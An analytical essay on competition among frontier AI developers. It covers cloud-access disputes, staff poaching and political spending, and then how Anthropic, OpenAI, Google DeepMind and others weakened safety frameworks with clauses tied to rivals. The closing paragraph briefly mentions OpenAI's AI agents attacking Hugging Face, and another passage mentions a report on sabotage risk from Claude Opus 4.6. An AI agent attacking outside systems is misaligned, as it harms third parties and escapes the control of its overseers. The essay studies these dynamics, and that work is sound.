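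OpenAI's reasoning was therefore close to what Hobbes allows, since it rested on a past breach and a new fact, Cursor's change of owner. One OpenAI executive said the decision came down to trust. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell answered that his company had relied on OpenAI as "neutral infrastructure" (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*).

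The threat would also have had a limited effect on Cursor, since OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, users could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts or reached the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract allowed, about 11 weeks, compared with the few days Windsurf had. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, so it stood to gain from the dispute.

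On 12 November, OpenAI extended the access without setting a new end date. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement that covers all its GPT-6 models, including Astra. By then, SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and that OpenAI improved its own safeguards. Neither company disclosed the price.

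OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses by TechCrunch: OpenAI wants more revenue before its own stock market listing, SpaceX wants to protect a tool that cost it $60 billion, and SpaceX would like OpenAI to rent its data centres as Anthropic does.

Whatever its motive, OpenAI wrote a stricter contract instead of ending the relationship, even though it had good reason to distrust its rival. In a war of all against all, that suspicion would have been enough to end the deal for good. But the two companies could enforce the new terms in court, and both stood to make money from them. The episode is evidence against the idea that rivals attack one another whenever they can, but it is not evidence that they can cooperate without an enforcer.

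### The contest for staff

Most American frontier developers have their main offices in California, where the law generally voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Unlike a truce in most other things, an agreement between developers not to recruit each other's staff would also be illegal and would wrong the employees it covered. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit over such an agreement.

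Meta started the fiercest hiring contest so far in June 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. By the end of the month, Mark Zuckerberg had announced 11 more recruits, seven of them from OpenAI.

The sums Meta offered are much less certain than the departures. Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people could expect close to that much. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, said the story of a $100 million bonus for them was fake news. Later reports put one researcher's package at about $250 million over four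 years and another's at more than $200 million, but both figures came from unnamed sources.

OpenAI responded by giving special bonuses to roughly 1,000 researchers and engineers in August. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff that he felt as though someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and that the company was reviewing pay. Amodei said Anthropic would not match individual offers, because it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally good colleague whom Zuckerberg had not happened to pick.

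Paying researchers more to change employers is ordinary competition, even at these prices. Chen's comparison with burglary is understandable but wrong, because researchers do not belong to their employers, and they gained a great deal from the contest. No theft like the one xAI alleged against OpenAI has come to light among Meta's recruits. High pay did not always keep those recruits, and at least two went back to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta.

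The movement continued in 2026, in several directions:

- In January, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that former OpenAI staff had founded less than a year earlier.
- In the same month Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Anthropic's alignment team.
- In February, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its work on preparing for severe risks.
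- In March, Max Schwarzer, who had led a large part of OpenAI's later-stage training, left for Anthropic.

The best-known figures on staff moves between firms come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers. In May 2025 it estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to one. Anthropic had kept 80% of the staff it had hired at least two years earlier, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

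These numbers fit Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract recruits, but they do not prove it. Anthropic was smaller and growing quickly, so it had more jobs to fill and fewer people to lose, and its shares were gaining value fast. SignalFire also published before Meta made its offers. Anthropic now has another way to keep employees. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a class of employee voting stock that its owners lose if they join a competitor.

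It is harder to tell whether safety researchers take their practices with them when they change companies. The best example is learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. Amodei and Jan Leike co-wrote an influential 2017 paper on the technique, when Amodei was at OpenAI and Leike at DeepMind. Amodei left to found Anthropic, and Leike later worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in 2024. All three companies have used the method. However, it would probably have spread without these moves, because the paper was public and the method made chatbots much more pleasant to use.

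There is even less evidence about the effects of the 2026 moves. Nobody has published any showing that Vallone's arrival at Anthropic or Scandinaro's at OpenAI changed a particular test or safeguard.

Hiring from rivals means that some people at competing companies know each other. Meta hired Shengjia Zhao and others from OpenAI in June 2025. A year later, he and his former colleague Jakub Pachocki signed the July letter on pacing.

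### Political money and Musk's lawsuit

Rival developers and people who work for them also fund opposing campaigns over AI law. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Brockman gave in his own name, not OpenAI's. The group favours one light set of national rules over separate state laws. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter safeguards. Meta set up its own political groups.

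Spending on elections is legal and ordinary for large companies, so this is not an attack in Hobbes's sense. But it complicates the developers' appeals for a common power over all of them. Brockman and Amodei both called for binding limits in November 2026, but by then each side had spent money supporting politicians with quite different ideas of what the law should require, so each can reasonably suspect the other of wanting a common power that favours its own side.

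Musk's suit against OpenAI was much more hostile. He helped found OpenAI as a non-profit and left its board in 2018. In 2024, when he already owned a direct competitor, he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying its original mission to enrich themselves. He eventually claimed $150 billion. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The judge dismissed his claims, and Musk has said he will appeal.

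Musk's suit went beyond ordinary competition, because winning would have badly damaged a rival without giving any customer a better product. It also bore little resemblance to war, since Musk took his grievance to court and lost because he filed too late.

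## Safety commitments weakened under competition

Rivals can sign a cloud contract partly because a court will enforce it, but they have much less assurance about each other's safety frameworks, which each company interprets for itself and can rewrite. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all reserved some right to do less on safety if their rivals did less. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause.

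### Anthropic's policy before and after

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model became dangerous in a particular way, the company would put matching safeguards in place before going further.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. These included filters that could withstand persistent misuse and protection against theft of the weights by criminals and other non-state actors. If ASL-3 was not ready, Anthropic could use a quicker substitute that protected equally well. Without one, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause the training of any equally capable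 model until its security was good enough.

Version 3.0, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | To carry out the measures Anthropic can achieve alone, and to recommend stricter ones to the whole industry |
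| Duty to stop | Pause training if the required security is missing | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required once AI can dramatically speed up AI development | Recommended for the industry |
| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when Anthropic deploys a model | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

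Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Leads at the frontier last about three months, so Anthropic would rarely have that evidence. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic must do at least as well. This requirement no longer applies if even one of those competitors cannot make such an argument.

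In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and gave up only promises about the future.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund criticise the company for letting people think the pledge was binding.

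### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it could not show that the risk was high either, because more powerful models came out before laboratory trials finished. US policy had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet meet its highest security standard, which is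 meant to stop attacks by the most capable states.

Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while careless ones raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". That fear is a poor excuse under Hobbes's rule that the suspicion must be new, because Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had rivals. The lack of federal regulation is a better excuse, because Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time models became this capable, and it could not have known in 2023 that they wouldn't be.

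Anthropic has since amended the policy four times. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic 2026). The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy does not require it. This creates no duty to pause, so rivals cannot rely on it. Another amendment let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But Anthropic also narrowed access to its unredacted risk reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees.

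### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. When it announced this version in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the level of risk in the world has changed.
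2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's provision is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote in two ways. It applies only after a rival releases a system, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold. It also requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival, which Anthropic's footnote did not require of Anthropic. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met its conditions, and outsiders could easily check only the second condition.

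The clause drew criticism at once, as Fortune (2025) reported. Critics also objected that OpenAI had made its tests for disinformation voluntary.

OpenAI later added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act. In it, OpenAI says it will keep using and revising the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where its practices exceed the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, so each company can relax its voluntary framework without necessarily changing the one it wrote for regulators. OpenAI still used the Preparedness Framework to classify GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and it is not known to have announced an adjustment under the clause.

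### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind added similar language to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, the same month Google dropped its weapons pledge. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. This language is broader than OpenAI's clause, since Google could hold back a safeguard merely because others had not adopted it.

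Meta's framework from the same month can have a similar effect, though less directly. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Once a rival has released a model that makes the attack possible, Meta's next model may no longer uniquely enable it, even if it is just as dangerous.

xAI published numerical limits in August 2025. One required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 prohibited questions on tests of dangerous knowledge. A limit like this does not change when a rival behaves badly, although xAI can still rewrite it.

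### How one release can loosen several frameworks

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, each require filters that stop 90 out of 100 test attacks. Firms A and B also have a clause like OpenAI's. Firm C then releases a dangerous model with much weaker filters.

| Event | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three keep the same standard | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C releases its model | 90 | 90 | 40 |
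| A confirms that the risk has changed and lowers its standard | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| B loses customers to A and lowers its own | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| A responds to B | 45 | 50 | 40 |

A and B remain more protective than C throughout, so they meet the fourth condition. Each can also argue that its change adds little danger, since an attacker could use C's model. C has therefore set the minimum for all three firms, although A and B never agreed to follow it.

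Without the fourth condition, A and B could drop to 40. If they could also act on forecasts, as Anthropic's footnote allowed, they could start dropping before C had released anything. A mistaken report about C's plans would then be enough to weaken both frameworks.

The third condition is the best safeguard against such a slide. If A's model is more capable than C's or has ten times as many users, weakening A's filters would create new danger, and A could not honestly claim otherwise. But none of the four conditions requires A to return to 90 if C repairs its filters.

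Anthropic's version 3.0 also contains a promise that could strengthen its safeguards under competition. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. Under a rule like this, if C invented a cheap filter that stopped 95 attacks, A and B would have to try to catch up. The rule does not cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic more than they cost the competitor, and Anthropic does not promise to delay a launch while it catches up.

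### How well companies keep shared promises

In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models, protect their model weights and report publicly on what significant new models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on these promises using only what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

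A zero here means a company had published no evidence that it protected its model weights, though it may have done so. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a promise that outsiders cannot check gives rivals little reason to keep their own promises.

Twenty companies eventually signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which called for each to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with a framework, including Anthropic, so at least eight signatories had none. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The promise had no exception for rivals' conduct, so the clauses about rivals that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have used are hard to reconcile with it.

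*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the companies could have improved considerably by adopting one another's practices. The grades don't measure whether the companies followed their frameworks.

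For the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, a panel of outside experts graded developers on their written policies and evidence of their conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers all received grades in the D range. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, so its standard is demanding. All three assessments predate Anthropic's version 3.0.

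Anyone can check whether a developer published a safety report at launch by comparing the dates. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report of its own, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report about six weeks later.

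Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for delaying its safety report on Grok 4, which suggests they saw prompt reporting as a shared norm. The complaint was less persuasive because OpenAI had itself omitted a report three months earlier.

### Was competition the cause?

The companies' own statements are the most direct evidence that competition weakened their commitments. Anthropic and Google both said that some safeguards make little sense unless other developers adopt them. However, a company that simply wanted to sell its product sooner would also prefer to blame its rivals.

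The timing is also consistent with competitive pressure. Google and OpenAI added their clauses within three months of the release of DeepSeek's R1. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's revision also came shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to the Financial Times, some testers now had days for work that had once taken months, and people familiar with the matter blamed pressure to release models quickly. But Anthropic had broadened its exception in October 2024, before R1's release, so R1 cannot have started the trend.

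Anthropic's timing suggests another motive. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the old policy required the company to show that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy and kept only a higher one, which it redefined in April and again in July.

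Anthropic may have changed the threshold because its model was about to reach it. But the company had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which did part of what the old rule would have required. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that very burdensome requirements at each threshold gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that its models had reached one. If so, competition affected the assessment of risk before it affected the policy, because a company without rivals would have lost less by pausing.

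When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken second place to products. His account suggests commercial pressure but not necessarily competition, because a company with no close rival might also neglect safety to sell more.

Some of the smaller changes have other explanations. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and then extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It argued that too few employees could carry out such a theft to change the risk much. The change may reflect a better understanding of the danger, but it also made the standard easier to meet just when it began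 to apply.

Many experts regard competition as a serious danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score among 24 risks. On average, the experts saw a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical countermeasures, their estimate fell to 10% or less. These figures measure expert opinion and cannot show why any company changed its policy.

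Competition was probably a major cause of the clauses about rivals and of Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge, since both refer directly to what competitors might do. There is much weaker evidence that competition caused the changes concerning testing intervals and insider threats.

### An experiment on falling behind

An experiment can test the effect of a race more directly than a company's history can. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 participants.

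In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than a player could expect to earn from the rounds themselves.

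Unsafe choices also made it more likely that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% chance of losing everything.

The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

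The findings about rivalry come from a later, exploratory analysis. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. For a player who had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last move was unsafe as if it was safe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result barely met the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.048) and missed it when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates were in the opposite direction, and a larger lead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices.

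The game also differs from the AI industry in ways that favour unsafe play. Two unsafe players earned twice as much per round as two safe ones, and the setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. A disaster at an AI company could harm its rivals and the public, which gives everyone a reason to want mutual restraint. The participants had no regulators, staff or reputation to consider. Fernández Domingos and Han had no group play without an opponent, so their experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

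The finding about copying an opponent applies better to AI developers than the one about falling behind, because the clauses about rivals permit similar behavior. But the players always saw their opponent's last move. Companies often have to guess what their rivals are doing, so a developer may cut corners because it wrongly believes a rival is doing so.

### Was the old pledge worth keeping?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its pledge and either fallen behind when it had to pause or used the footnote to escape the pledge, which would have tempted it to play down the danger. They thought it more honest to drop a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like Anthropic's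 risk reports.

Anthropic's conduct in autumn 2026 weakens part of this defence. It delayed a training run by at least six weeks and held back new models without any promise from its competitors to do the same, so a developer can evidently stop alone for a short time. But the old policy might eventually have required security against hostile states, which could take years to build, and a six-week delay does not show that Anthropic could have stopped for that long.

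Under the old pledge in the 2025 policy, outsiders could have compared Anthropic's published thresholds and safeguards to assess whether it was obliged to stop. When Anthropic delayed in November, it chose the date, the length and the conditions for starting again, and its competitors had no rule for predicting these choices. The White House Accord, signed two months earlier, did not provide such a rule.

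OpenAI could arguably have used its clause that same autumn by citing GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that Anthropic considered close to Mythos, because anyone could strip the safeguards from its public weights. Instead, OpenAI held models back and strengthened its own safeguards. But after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, any loosening would have been very hard to defend in public, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it would use the clause in a year without such an incident.
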